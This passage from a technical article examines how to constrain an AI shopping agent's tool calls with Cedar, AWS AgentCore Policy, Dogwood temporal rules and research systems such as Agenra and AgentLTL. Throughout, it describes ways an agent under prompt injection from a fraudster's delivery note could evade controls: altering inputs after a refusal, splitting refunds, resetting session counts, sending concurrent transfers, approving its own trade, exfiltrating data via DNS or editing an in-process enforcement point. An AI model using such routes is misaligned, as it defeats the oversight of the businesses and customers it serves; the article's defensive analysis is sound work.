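| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

All 15 authors worked at AWS when they did this research, and some details of the test favored Cedar. The test used OpenFGA's in-memory storage, which OpenFGA's developers told them was mainly for debugging and not built for speed. All three applications have nested groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in support for, but the Rego policies had to search for indirect memberships during each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that computing memberships beforehand makes Rego scale much better, although this moves some of the authorization logic into the application.

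The measurements also leave out the time to load data, read policies and send requests over a network. In a real system, these steps could easily take longer than the decision itself.

The speed differences hardly matter for the shop's agent, because even the slowest time in the table is about three milliseconds, while a language model often takes a second or more to write a tool call. Speed would matter more in a service that makes many decisions for every page it displays, such as one that checks each file in a long list.

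## How are Cedar policies applied to an agent's tool calls?

The shop could run Cedar's engine itself and write its own enforcement point, or it could buy a finished version from AWS, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which is part of AWS's services for running agents. AWS introduced a preview in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and announced the full release in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

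In this service, a gateway enforces the policies. The shop registers its refund, discount, lookup and email tools with the gateway, and the agent calls them through it using MCP. The shop then attaches a policy engine, which can serve several gateways and hold up to 1,000 policies, according to AWS's *Policy Overview*. From then on, the gateway blocks any tool call that no policy permits, so the agent can't use any of the four tools until the shop writes its first permit.

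### From tool descriptions to a schema

An MCP tool comes with a description of its inputs. For example, the refund tool in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has one required input, a whole number called `amount`. AgentCore turns these descriptions into a Cedar schema, following the rules in AWS's *Schema constraints*. Each tool becomes an action, and each input becomes a typed field of `context.input`. Whole numbers become `Long`, other numbers `Decimal`, text `String` and true-or-false values `Bool`. The validator can then check the shop's policies without anyone at the shop writing a schema.

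The shop can't add its own types to this schema. The principal is either a user with a login token or an AWS IAM identity, and the resource is the gateway. There is no `Customer` or `Order` type, so the shop would have to rewrite `small-refunds` without the ownership test `resource.owner == principal`, which has no equivalent. For Maria's order, the engine receives only the identifier that the model put in the tool call, so the refund tool itself has to check that the order is hers.

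It is also unclear whether policies can compare dates. AWS gives an example that compares an `orderDate` input with the current time, `context.system.now`. But *Schema constraints* names `context.input` as the only context that ordinary policies can use, and *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported. The pages may describe different versions of the service. Even where the comparison works, the model supplies the order date in the tool call, so it could give a recent date for an old order.

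### One allowed discount and two refusals

AWS's main example gives platinum customers a bulk discount on 50 or more items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. For the shop, the policy would look roughly like this:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Discounts___bulk_discount",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop-gateway>"
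)
when {
    context.input.orderQuantity >= 50 &&
    principal.hasTag("tier") &&
    principal.getTag("tier") == "Platinum"
}
unless {
    context.input.productTypes.containsAny(
        ["limited_edition", "seasonal_specials"])
};
```

AWS's version leaves `resource` unconstrained in its scope, but according to *Getting started*, the service rejects a policy that names a specific action without naming a gateway.

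Suppose Maria is a platinum customer who wants the discount on 60 kettles. When she signs in, the shop's login service issues a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed record of facts about her. The agent's program sends this token to the gateway with each tool call. The model writes a call to the discount tool with an `orderQuantity` of 60 and `productTypes` containing only "kitchenware".

The gateway intercepts the call and builds a Cedar request. It takes the principal's identifier from the token and attaches the token's other facts, such as Maria's tier, to the principal as tags. The action comes from the tool's name, the resource is the gateway, and the call's inputs go into `context.input`. The engine evaluates the policy and returns Allow. The gateway then forwards the call to the discount tool and passes the result back to the agent.

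| Tier in the token | Quantity in the call | Product types in the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 60 | kitchenware | Allow |
| Gold | 60 | kitchenware | Deny |
| Platinum | 60 | kitchenware, limited_edition | Deny |

The gold customer fails the tier test, and the limited-edition order falls under the `unless` clause. In both cases no permit applies, so the engine denies the request by default and the discount tool does not run. The agent receives a tool result marked as an error. In the example from AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the result includes a message that no policy applies to the request. The agent cannot tell from this message whether the tier or the product type caused the denial.

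### What the model can change

The model doesn't write the token, and changing a fact in it would invalidate the signature, so a fraudster's delivery note can't turn a gold customer into a platinum one. But the token can be out of date. In the sample setup in AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, a token lasts 60 minutes by default. If the shop lowered Maria's tier just after she signed in, she could still get platinum discounts for almost an hour. The token must also be hers. In one of AWS's refund examples, the username is `refund-agent`, and a token for the agent wouldn't include Maria's tier.

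The quantity and the product types come from the model, so the policy can only restrict the values that the gateway accepts. After the refusal for limited-edition products, the model could resend the call without `limited_edition` in the list, and the engine would allow it. The discount tool therefore has to check both values against the actual order.

Optional inputs can cause the same problem as the lamp's missing order date. If `productTypes` were optional and the `unless` clause first checked that it exists, the model could get the discount by omitting the list. The shop should require every input that a restriction depends on.

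A policy gives much stronger protection when it compares an input with a fact from the token. For the lookup tool, the shop could use this condition:

```
when { context.input.customerId == principal.id }
```

If the shop uses the same identifiers for logins and customer records, the agent can open only the signed-in customer's record.

The shop can also correct a tool call before the engine evaluates it. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an interceptor, a function that runs at the gateway and can change a request before the policy check. Its interceptor replaces the user's token with one limited to the user's organization. The shop could write an interceptor that replaces the model's quantity with the quantity in the actual order. The shop would then have to trust this code as much as the policies, because a mistake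 would make the engine evaluate the wrong request, as happened with Cedar's component for Express.

### Hiding tools that no policy could permit

When the agent asks which tools are available, the gateway omits those that the current policies would always deny. There is no tool call yet, so the engine doesn't have the call's inputs. It uses partial evaluation, which means it fills in the values it knows and simplifies what is left of the policies.

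When Maria's agent asks, the engine already knows her tier. The discount policy's condition therefore simplifies to:

`orderQuantity ≥ 50 and no excluded product type`

Some tool calls would meet this condition, so the gateway lists the discount tool. For the gold customer, the tier test is false, so the whole condition is false whatever the inputs are. The gateway then leaves the discount tool out if no other permit covers it.

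AWS slightly overstates the protection when it argues that an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. A fraudster could put a hidden tool's name in a delivery note, and the model could then try to call it. The gateway would refuse, since it checks every call, including calls to hidden tools. The main benefit of hiding tools is probably that the model wastes less time on calls that would fail.

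Partial evaluation can also miss conflicts between policies that a solver would find. The earlier pair of policies permitted gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars and forbade those under 500. When the amount is unknown, neither condition simplifies to false, so the refund tool would probably stay on the list even though the engine would deny every refund.

### Checks when the shop adds a policy

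The service normally rejects that pair when someone tries to add it. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two checks on a new policy. The first compares it with the schemas of all the gateways that use the engine. The second analyzes it together with every policy already in the engine to find any that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. By default, the service rejects the policy if either check finds a problem. The shop can turn off the second check with the `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` setting, but it can then add conflicting policies.

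AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small mistake that both checks would miss. Its policy is meant to limit refunds to 500 dollars or less but requires `context.input.amount < 500`, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

### Trying out policies on real traffic

The shop might notice that mistake by running the policy in log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates real tool calls and records the results without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to set either a single policy to log-only, while the others continue to control the agent, or the whole engine. If the whole engine is log-only, the gateway lets every tool call through, even calls that no policy permits, which would be dangerous for a refund tool that is already paying out money.

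For a single policy, the service counts the calls whose decision would have changed if the policy had been active. This count complements Cedar Analysis, whose solver can prove that a new rule is less permissive. Log-only mode can show how many customers the rule would have blocked last week, but the count covers only the calls the agent made during the trial.

The count can also mislead when policies depend on each other, because the service tests each log-only policy against the active policies alone. Suppose the shop permits refunds under 500 dollars and is testing two log-only policies, a permit for refunds under 1,000 dollars and a forbid for refunds over 700. For an 800-dollar refund, the service reports that the new permit would change the decision to Allow. It reports no change for the forbid, since the active policies already deny the refund. If the shop activated both, the policies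 would still deny the refund.

Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tried the engine-wide LOG_ONLY setting during the preview. A test refund of 2,000 dollars went through despite a 1,000-dollar limit, as expected. The gateway's ordinary log entries looked the same for this refund and for a permitted one of 500 dollars. The denial appeared only in the traces, which record each step of a request in more detail.

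A log with no denials may also mean the engine isn't running. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* warns that if the gateway lacks permission to read the engine's configuration, log-only mode can fail silently until someone turns enforcement on. The shop could check for this by sending a test call that breaks a rule and confirming that the trace records a denial, as Kanno did.

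### Speed and independent trials

AWS says that Cedar is fast and that its limited evaluation time lets agents work without disruption, but the post includes no measurements from the service. Cutler and colleagues' timings cover only the Cedar engine.

Kanno's logs give a rough upper limit on how long the policy check took. The gateway handled the 500-dollar refund in about 0.59 seconds and the 2,000-dollar one in 0.30 seconds. These times include running the refund function, so the policy check took less. Two calls during a preview are too few to establish how long the check usually takes or how it slows down under heavy use. The trace has a separate entry for the authorization step, but its start and end times are identical, so it can't be used to measure the check.

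Independent accounts of the service are mostly trials and tutorials. レオナ's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた* tests the service after its full release with an agent that can order office supplies only if they cost less than 5,000 yen. Xebia, a consultancy, gives an example in which a prompt injection causes a model to approve a 2,000-dollar expense claim through a tool meant for amounts up to 50 dollars. These accounts show that outsiders can set up the service, but not how well it works with thousands of customers.

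*When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes an error Jinno got when listing tools after attaching an engine to an existing gateway. According to AWS's page on permissions, this error occurs when the gateway doesn't have permission to consult the engine. Such a gateway refuses all tool calls, even those the policies permit. This would inconvenience the shop's customers, but it is safer than letting every call through.

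### Calls that the gateway does not check

AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but states in the same post that enforcement covers only the tool traffic that goes through the gateway. MCP servers can also offer prompts, which are ready-made instructions, and resources, which are data such as files for the model to read. AWS states that the gateway always allows both, regardless of the Cedar policies. If the shop offered its customer list as an MCP resource instead of through the lookup tool, its policies would not protect the list.

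Many agents also have local tools for tasks such as reading files or executing code, which run inside or beside the agent's own program. Calls to these tools never reach the gateway. An agent that can execute code may be able to contact other systems directly, and if it finds a password or token, as the PocketOS agent did, it can use that credential on those systems.

The shop therefore has to limit the agent's network access as well. The security company Trend Micro explains that the owner's network controls do not apply to outgoing traffic from an agent running in AgentCore's public network mode. The shop can restrict which systems the agent contacts by running it in a virtual private cloud, a private section of AWS's network. AWS recommends a rule requiring all agents to run in approved private networks.

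Even then, data could leak through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the addresses of websites. AWS re:Post warns that a misdirected coding agent could look up a website whose name contains a customer's details, and the owner of that website's domain could read them from the lookup.

The tools also need protection from callers that bypass the gateway. For programs on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service, AWS recommends a rule that accepts calls from the gateway's IAM role and denies all others. A role is an identity that approved people or programs can take on. Anyone who can take on the gateway's role can call the program, so the shop also has to restrict who can take it on. If the refund tool runs elsewhere, the shop needs an equivalent restriction there.

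### Checks inside the agent's loop

A policy check can also run inside the agent's program. In a demonstration described on HackerNoon, the developer added an enforcement point to OpenClaw, an agent framework, immediately before the step that runs a tool. The enforcement point sends a request to a separate Cedar engine and runs the tool only if the engine allows it. There, it can check local tools as well as remote ones.

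When Cedar denies an action, the agent receives the reason and, where appropriate, a hint about what would be allowed. It can then change its plan, ask for approval or give up. For example, if the shop's agent learned that a $600 refund was over the limit, it could pass the case to a supervisor instead of trying other amounts until one worked. AWS's gateway also lets the agent continue after a refusal, but its example message gives the agent less information.

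A model under a fraudster's influence could use more detailed reasons to find inputs that the policy accepts, such as two refunds of 300 dollars. The shop could instead give the agent a simple reason, such as "needs a supervisor", and keep the exact limit in its own logs.

The demonstration shows that this arrangement can work, but it does not measure how often agents replan sensibly. Its developer also describes the policies as too simple for real use. Placing the check in the agent's program creates a risk that a gateway avoids. If the agent can execute code or edit files on the same computer, it may be able to change the enforcement point or run a command without it. The separate Cedar engine could not detect this because it would never receive a request.

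### A policy engine in every service

A third option is to put an enforcement point in each service that the agent uses. The refund service would then check every refund, whether the request came through the gateway, from an agent with a stolen token, or from a staff member.

The refund service also has better information than the gateway, which would have to rely on what the model put in the call. The service can read from its own records who owns Maria's order, when she placed it and what it contains. It can pass the order to Cedar as an entity, with a schema that the shop controls, so `old-orders` and the ownership test would work as written earlier.

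AWS objects that checks spread across many tools and services are hard to audit and manage. This objection is strongest when the rules are written in program code, and weaker when the services all use Cedar and share a set of policies. Even then, the shop would need to build an enforcement point for each service, supply it with correct data and update the policies everywhere at the same time. It also may not control services that other companies run. Unless each request identifies the agent as well as the customer, the refund service can't set a lower limit for the agent than for Maria's own requests on the website.

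The two approaches can work together. In the design HKU SPACE describes, a gateway first checks whether an agent may use a tool to query a company's data. A separate service, AWS Lake Formation, then restricts the rows and columns each user can see. The shop could use the gateway to control which tools the agent may call and the amounts it may request, and have the refund service enforce the rules about ownership and order dates.

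## Can the rules cover sequences of actions?

Because Cedar is stateless, its policies can't limit a series of refunds by themselves. Suppose the shop wants to allow five refunds in a conversation and refuse the sixth. If the fifth and sixth requests have the same principal, action, resource and context, Cedar has to allow both or deny both. Even if the requests include different times, Cedar can't use those times to count the earlier refunds.

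The rule "only after a supervisor approves" fails for the same reason, because the refund request looks the same before and after the approval. The rule "no more than 5,000 dollars in total" also fails, because a request for 2,000 dollars looks the same whether the agent has already refunded nothing or 4,000 dollars.

### When the application keeps the history

If the application sends a count of earlier refunds with each request, a policy can refuse the sixth:

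```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.refundsThisWeek >= 5 };
```

This is ordinary Cedar, so evaluation stays fast and Cedar Analysis still works. The solver can prove that the policies allow no refund when the count is five or more. The application decides what to count, so the number could cover a week, a year or several accounts belonging to one customer.

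But the shop now depends on code that no policy describes. Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues (2026), in *Strobilus*, object that this mixes permission rules with program code again. Every program that issues refunds has to update the count at the right moment. If one doesn't, the customer gets extra refunds, and an auditor won't find the error by reading the policy. An XACML obligation could require the enforcement point to update the count, but Baldo and colleagues point out that the engine could not tell whether it had done so.

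Requests that arrive together can also exceed the limit. Suppose Maria has had four refunds and two more requests arrive at once. If the application reads the count for both before it updates either, Cedar receives a count of four each time and allows both, so Maria ends up with six. To prevent this, the application has to handle her refunds one at a time or reserve a place in the count before it asks Cedar.

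### How Dogwood reads earlier tool calls

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds temporal policies to Cedar. A temporal policy's decision depends on earlier events as well as the current request. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Default deny still applies, and a forbid still overrides every permit.

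In AgentCore, the policy engine keeps the history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event. A `request` event means the engine authorized a call, and a `response` event means the tool then returned successfully. An `error` event means the engine denied the call or the tool failed. All three contain the call's inputs, and a `response` event also contains the tool's outputs.

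Suppose the shop adds a tool, `ask_supervisor`, that shows a proposed refund to a supervisor and returns the answer. The approval rule could then be:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop-gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___ask_supervisor"::response{
        eventResource:   resource,
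        input.orderId:   context.input.orderId,
        input.amount:    context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Inside the braces, `input` and `output` refer to the earlier call and `context.input` to the current one. The permit applies only if a supervisor approved the same amount for the same order within the last hour. The `eventResource` line, which AgentCore requires in every such condition, limits the search to the same gateway. The shop also needs an ordinary permit for `ask_supervisor`. Without it, the engine would deny that call and record an error, and no refund could follow.

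AWS's documentation lists these operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event happened in the time window | A supervisor approved this refund |
| `since within` | One event happened in the window, and a condition has held ever since | The agent has completed no refund since the last approval |
| `count` | The number of matching events in the window | At most five refunds |
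| `sum` | The total of one field over the matching events | At most 5,000 dollars |

InfoQ lists shorter forms from Dogwood's standard library, including `count_within` and `sum_within`. It also lists `count_distinct_within`, which could limit how many different customers' records the agent opens, and `bind`, which names a total so that a policy can compare it with the current request. AgentCore's documentation writes counts out in full. In that form, the condition for a forbid on the sixth refund is:

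```
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund"::request{
                    eventResource: resource } && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 5
};
```

The expression sets `n` to the number of refund requests in the last 24 hours, including the current one. The sixth request therefore makes `n` equal to six, and the forbid rule applies. `tp(t)` gives each event its own point in time, apparently so that identical requests count separately.

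These operators are based on part of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that a formula can refer to other moments, "metric" that it can measure the time between them, and "first-order" that it can use variables for values such as an order or an amount. The approval rule corresponds to this formula:

`refund(o, a) → ONCE[0, 1h] approved(o, a)`

The agent may refund amount `a` on order `o` only if that amount was approved for that order within the last hour.

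Cedar still makes the decision and remains stateless. Before Cedar runs, Dogwood's interpreter checks the temporal condition against the history and adds the result as a context field. In effect, the approval condition becomes `when { context.approvedWithinHour }` (the field name is invented for this example). This resembles the shop's own `refundsThisWeek`, except that the interpreter keeps the history and fills in the field, and the policy defines what the field means.

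### Three transfers at the same moment

A temporal policy can work for sequential calls but fail when calls overlap. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, but it sends three $2,000 transfers before any of them has finished.

| Transfer | Total of requests, including this one | Total of responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 0 |
| Second | 4,000 | 0 |
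| Third | 6,000 | 0 |

A policy that sums requests refuses the third transfer. Changing one word so that the policy sums responses instead makes the total zero each time, so it allows all three transfers and 6,000 dollars leaves the account.

AgentCore authorizes only one request at a time in each session, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). A first transfer can still be running when the engine decides whether to allow a second, so this does not remove the problem.

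Summing requests has a smaller drawback. The engine records the request when it authorizes the call, so a refund that fails afterwards still uses up part of the budget. Negative amounts are a worse problem, unless the shop's policies already exclude them. Even if the refund tool rejected a refund of minus 3,000 dollars, the authorized request would lower the total and allow more real refunds.

### Approvals that work only once

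The shop's approval rule lets the agent issue the same approved refund again and again for an hour. The `since` operator can limit each approval to one refund:

```
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund"::response{
        eventResource: resource }
    since within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___ask_supervisor"::response{
        eventResource:   resource,
        input.orderId:   context.input.orderId,
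        input.amount:    context.input.amount,
        output.approved: true }
};
```

This condition holds if a supervisor approved the refund in the last hour and the agent has completed no refund since. The check for earlier refunds has to look for responses, because the current call already counts as a request and would cancel its own approval. But if the agent sends two refund requests together, the engine will probably allow both, since neither has finished. AWS advises waiting for each call to finish before sending one that depends on it, but an agent under a fraudster's influence might not wait. The shop could prevent this by adding a forbid policy that counts requests for the same order and blocks the second.

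Who records the approval also matters. AgentCore combines the session ID with the user's identity, so a supervisor who approved the refund under her own login would create an event in a different session from Maria's. The approval therefore has to come back as the output of a tool that the agent calls in Maria's session, and that tool has to verify that a supervisor gave it.

The approval rule in AWS's example of a private bank's trading agent is flawed. It checks `input.status`, which the caller of the approval tool writes. If the agent can call that tool, it can approve its own trade.

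The bank's other rules have more basic faults. AWS writes the price check, the $60,000 cap and the approval requirement as separate permits for the same trading tool, and explains that a trade goes ahead if all the policies permit it. But in Dogwood, as in Cedar, one permit is enough, so an agent that has just looked up a price could trade far beyond the cap. Another permit is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but it uses `unless` where `when` belongs, so it permits trades only when the adviser has been out of contact for that long.

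The shop can avoid the first mistake by writing one permit for refunds and a separate forbid for each limit. Most of the caps and rate limits in AWS's documentation are also forbids.

### What AgentCore remembers

The interpreter has to store and search events, and InfoQ reports that evaluation time can depend on the length of the log. AgentCore limits this work by allowing at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a time window of 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The shop therefore can't use Dogwood in AgentCore to refuse a third refund in one week.

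Each session has its own history, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS warns that a caller who controls the ID can reset a count by starting a new session, so the limit won't stop a determined caller. The shop's server should choose the ID, and the model should not be able to change it. But if every conversation has its own ID, Maria can start another conversation and get five more refunds. Using one ID per customer per day would prevent that, but AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because each session handles only one authorization at a time.

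AWS's post about the bank and its documentation differ on what happens when a request has no ID. According to the post, the gateway generates one, which would let an agent start every call with an empty history and avoid all limits based on counting earlier calls. According to the documentation, the gateway does not generate one and the request fails if the engine has a temporal policy, which is clearly safer.

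Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the engine's active sessions, and their replacements start with no history. If the shop changes a rule at noon, customers who have used up their five refunds can get five more. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces separate rate limiting in the gateway, but the shop would probably still need the refund service's own records to track a weekly total in dollars.

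The history also lacks calls that bypass the gateway, such as those to local tools. For these, AWS has a second product, an open-source sandbox that checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands, code or API calls (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). Maldonado (2026), in *Strands Box, software abierto que aísla agentes de IA*, reports that the sandbox uses Dogwood policies.

According to InfoQ, AWS intends Dogwood's open-source interpreter for testing the language, not for production. A company that wants to run Dogwood in production on its own would need to add trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, and durable storage. It would also need a rule for deleting old events, because the history of an agent's calls contains customers' data.

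### Losing the solver

The biggest drawback is that Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions. AWS gives this as the reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

The translation into context fields suggests why the loss is hard to avoid. A solver could treat `approvedWithinHour` as an unknown true-or-false value and still prove that some refunds are impossible regardless of the history. But it would have no information about how such fields relate to each other. If one policy required an approval in the last hour and another in the last two hours, the solver could report a case where the first condition is true and the second false. No real history could produce that case, so the analysis would no longer be complete.

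The loss matters more because temporal policies are harder to check by eye than ordinary ones. For ordinary policies, a solver would immediately find that a permit with no cap makes another permit's cap ineffective, which is the check the bank's example needs.

AWS has since returned to formal analysis in Greenlight, a service it released as a preview in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight finds conflicting rules and paths to resources outside an agent's approved access, then deploys the approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box. In UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, AWS vice president Shawn Bice claims that Greenlight should make it possible to verify all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model. If that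 includes temporal conditions, Greenlight would restore some of the formal analysis lost in Dogwood. Neither article says whether it does, and the usefulness of the result would depend on how closely the model matches the real tools.

### Rules that blocking cannot enforce

An engine that can only allow or block calls cannot enforce some rules about sequences. When a particular call would break a rule, such as a sixth refund or a refund without approval, the engine can enforce the rule by blocking that call.

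A rule might also require that every refund eventually lead to a notice to the finance team. The engine can never detect a violation of this rule, because the notice might still come. With a one-hour deadline, the engine could detect a violation but not prevent it, because the agent breaks the rule by doing nothing, which leaves no action to block. The enforcement point would have to send the notice itself.

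Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can suppress some actions and cause others. They show that, within a large class of rules, such an enforcer can guarantee a rule if and only if the rule is equivalent to one in a certain restricted form. The rules an enforcement point can guarantee therefore depend on which actions it can suppress or cause, as well as on the policy language.

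The shop can often replace a rule about the future with one about the past. For example, it could forbid a new refund until the agent has sent the notice for the previous one. The agent could then fail to send only the notice for the last refund. Dogwood's conditions are about the past, and InfoQ reports that AWS plans to support rules about what must eventually happen.

AgentLTL, a research language for rules about an agent's calls, supports rules about both the past and the future. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that every search must eventually lead to a citation. The system blocks a call only if it definitely breaks a rule. It checks rules about the future after the run has ended, when it can only report a failure.

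### Three other ways to keep state

The research systems AgentLTL, Strobilus and Agenra store different information. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) designed Agenra for permissions that an agent uses up.

| System | What it remembers | Main proofs | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strobilus | Attributes and groups of Cedar entities | Updates always end and cause no type errors | One client-server application |
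| Agenra | Permissions used, approvals and the origin of each value | Certain policy changes keep every permitted workflow | 51 policy changes |
| AgentLTL | Every call, its arguments and its result | None claimed | Seven models on 12 kinds of workflow |

Strobilus stays closest to Cedar. It leaves Cedar's syntax and engine unchanged and adds short programs that run after a decision but before enforcement. For a limit on refunds, the Cedar policy would require `principal.refundsLeft > 0`, and Strobilus would update the number:

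```
on allow {
    updateAttribute(principal, "refundsLeft",
                    principal.refundsLeft - 1);
}
```

As written, this would subtract one after every action that Cedar allows, including a customer lookup. Strobilus can identify which policies applied, so the shop could restrict the update to decisions that used its refund permit. Baldo and colleagues also show how to move a service out of a trusted group after it contacts an insecure one. The shop could use this to withdraw the agent's right to issue refunds after it opens a message from outside.

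Since the policies remain ordinary Cedar, the solver should still be able to analyze each decision, though not the updates between decisions. Storing a single number also avoids searching a growing log, but the shop has to decide in advance what to store. A new rule about discounts couldn't depend on last week's discounts if nobody had recorded them.

Baldo and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that Cedar's developers use. They built a prototype in Rust and found that it could be faster than keeping the state in the application. They tested it on one of Cedar's example applications, so the results give little idea of how well it would work with agents.

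Agenra gives each permission a number of uses, which makes changing a policy risky because widening a permission can block a call that was allowed before. Suppose one permission allows a single refund for the toaster and the next allows a single refund for the kettle. The shop then widens the first to cover either item. Agenra counts each call against the first matching permission that has uses left, so a kettle refund now uses up the widened permission. A toaster refund then fails, because the remaining permission covers only the kettle, though the agent could refund the kettle a second time. In Cedar, widening a permit never takes away access.

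A better method of choosing which permission to use up would not always help. If one permission covers items A and B and another covers A and C, a call for A has to use up one of them. The monitor must choose before the next call arrives, and that call may be for whichever of B or C is no longer covered.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check each change by comparing the old permissions with the new ones. If every call that the old permissions accept also succeeds under the new ones at each step, every old workflow still works. In a test on 51 changes that they wrote, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The checks also certified a real change that raised the agent's quota in an open-source application.

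A certified change can still be unsafe. In an application that should email a report once, raising the quota to two preserved every workflow but let the agent send the report again. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time and that tools return the same results under both policies. They don't cover the Python code that passes calls to the verified core.

Agenra handles approvals more strictly than the Dogwood example. It ties each approval to one exact call and uses it up before the tool runs, so a second call can't reuse it. A failed call still counts as a use. Its quotas, however, limit the number of uses rather than the dollar amount. The shop could cap total refunds at 5,000 dollars by allowing five refunds of up to 1,000 dollars each, but five small refunds would also exhaust the quota.

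Elkoussy and Perez tested how agents behave when a monitor interrupts them, using seven models and 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. In the third, it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

The warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gains among the weakest. Two strong models did slightly worse. Agents rarely retried a blocked call. Ending the run gave the worst results for four models because they had no chance to recover. This supports returning a refusal to the agent and letting it continue, as AgentCore does. But a shop can't allow a forbidden refund on the second attempt, and no setting blocked a call permanently while letting the agent keep trying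 other actions without limit.

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model using compliance with the rules as a reward. On kinds of tasks held back from training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. Such training could reduce how often the gateway has to refuse a call, but it doesn't guarantee that the next call will comply. The tasks used arithmetic tools with names such as `tool_a`, and the rules were generated by a program with access to the correct sequence of calls, whereas the shop would have to write its own rules.

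## Can language models write the policies, and can people check them?

AWS's bank example used permits where it needed forbids, so even people who know Dogwood well make mistakes in it. The shop's owner knows neither Dogwood nor Cedar and would rather write her rules in English. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service accepts either Cedar or plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar.

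### The generate-and-check loop

Suppose the owner writes, "Gold and platinum customers may have refunds of up to 500 dollars." The model receives this sentence together with the schema that AgentCore made from the tool descriptions, and it drafts a policy. The validator checks the names and types. The solver then looks for rules that never apply, always apply or conflict with others. Any findings go back to the model, which tries again. Three drafts might go like this:

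| Draft | Mistake | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `refundAmount`, but the tool's input is `amount` | Validator |
| 2 | Requires the tier to be both gold and platinum | Solver |
| 3 | Sets the limit at 5,000 dollars | Neither |

The third draft has this condition:

```
when {
    principal.hasTag("tier") &&
    ["Gold", "Platinum"].contains(principal.getTag("tier")) &&
    context.input.amount <= 5000
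};
```

The policy is valid, applies to some requests and not others, and has no conflicts. The number 500 appears only in the owner's sentence, which the validator and solver don't read.

A second language model could compare the draft with the sentence and would probably detect an extra zero. On harder rules, though, the shop would be relying on one model to check another's work. The solver can catch the mistake only if the loop includes a separate formal statement of the limit.

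### Floors and ceilings

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, produce that statement before the model writes the policy. Their system, AutoCedar, states the requirements as small Cedar policies of two kinds. The final policy must allow everything that a floor allows, and it must not allow anything that a ceiling denies. If `F` is the set of requests that the floors allow, `C` the set within the ceilings and `P` the set that the policy allows, the solver checks that:

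`F ⊆ P ⊆ C`

The third draft fails if the ceiling is 500 dollars. The solver might return a 3,000-dollar refund to a gold customer as a counterexample, and AutoCedar would prompt the model to tighten the policy.

A model also drafts the material for the floors and ceilings. It proposes a schema, works out which sentences affect which actions, and writes one Cedar condition for each sentence. A reviewer (a person or another model) approves each piece, and ordinary code combines them. If the model writes 5,000 at this stage and the reviewer misses it, the solver will certify the wrong limit. The reviewer has a better chance of noticing, though, because each condition is short and shown in plain English beside the sentence it came from.

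People also need to review the schema. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download tracks from their own album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. No later check can detect this error, because the floors and ceilings use the same schema.

The floors are permits, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining them already gives a policy that passes every check AutoCedar builds. The model's final draft may be shorter or easier to read, but whether it is right depends almost entirely on the floors and ceilings.

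### How often AutoCedar was right

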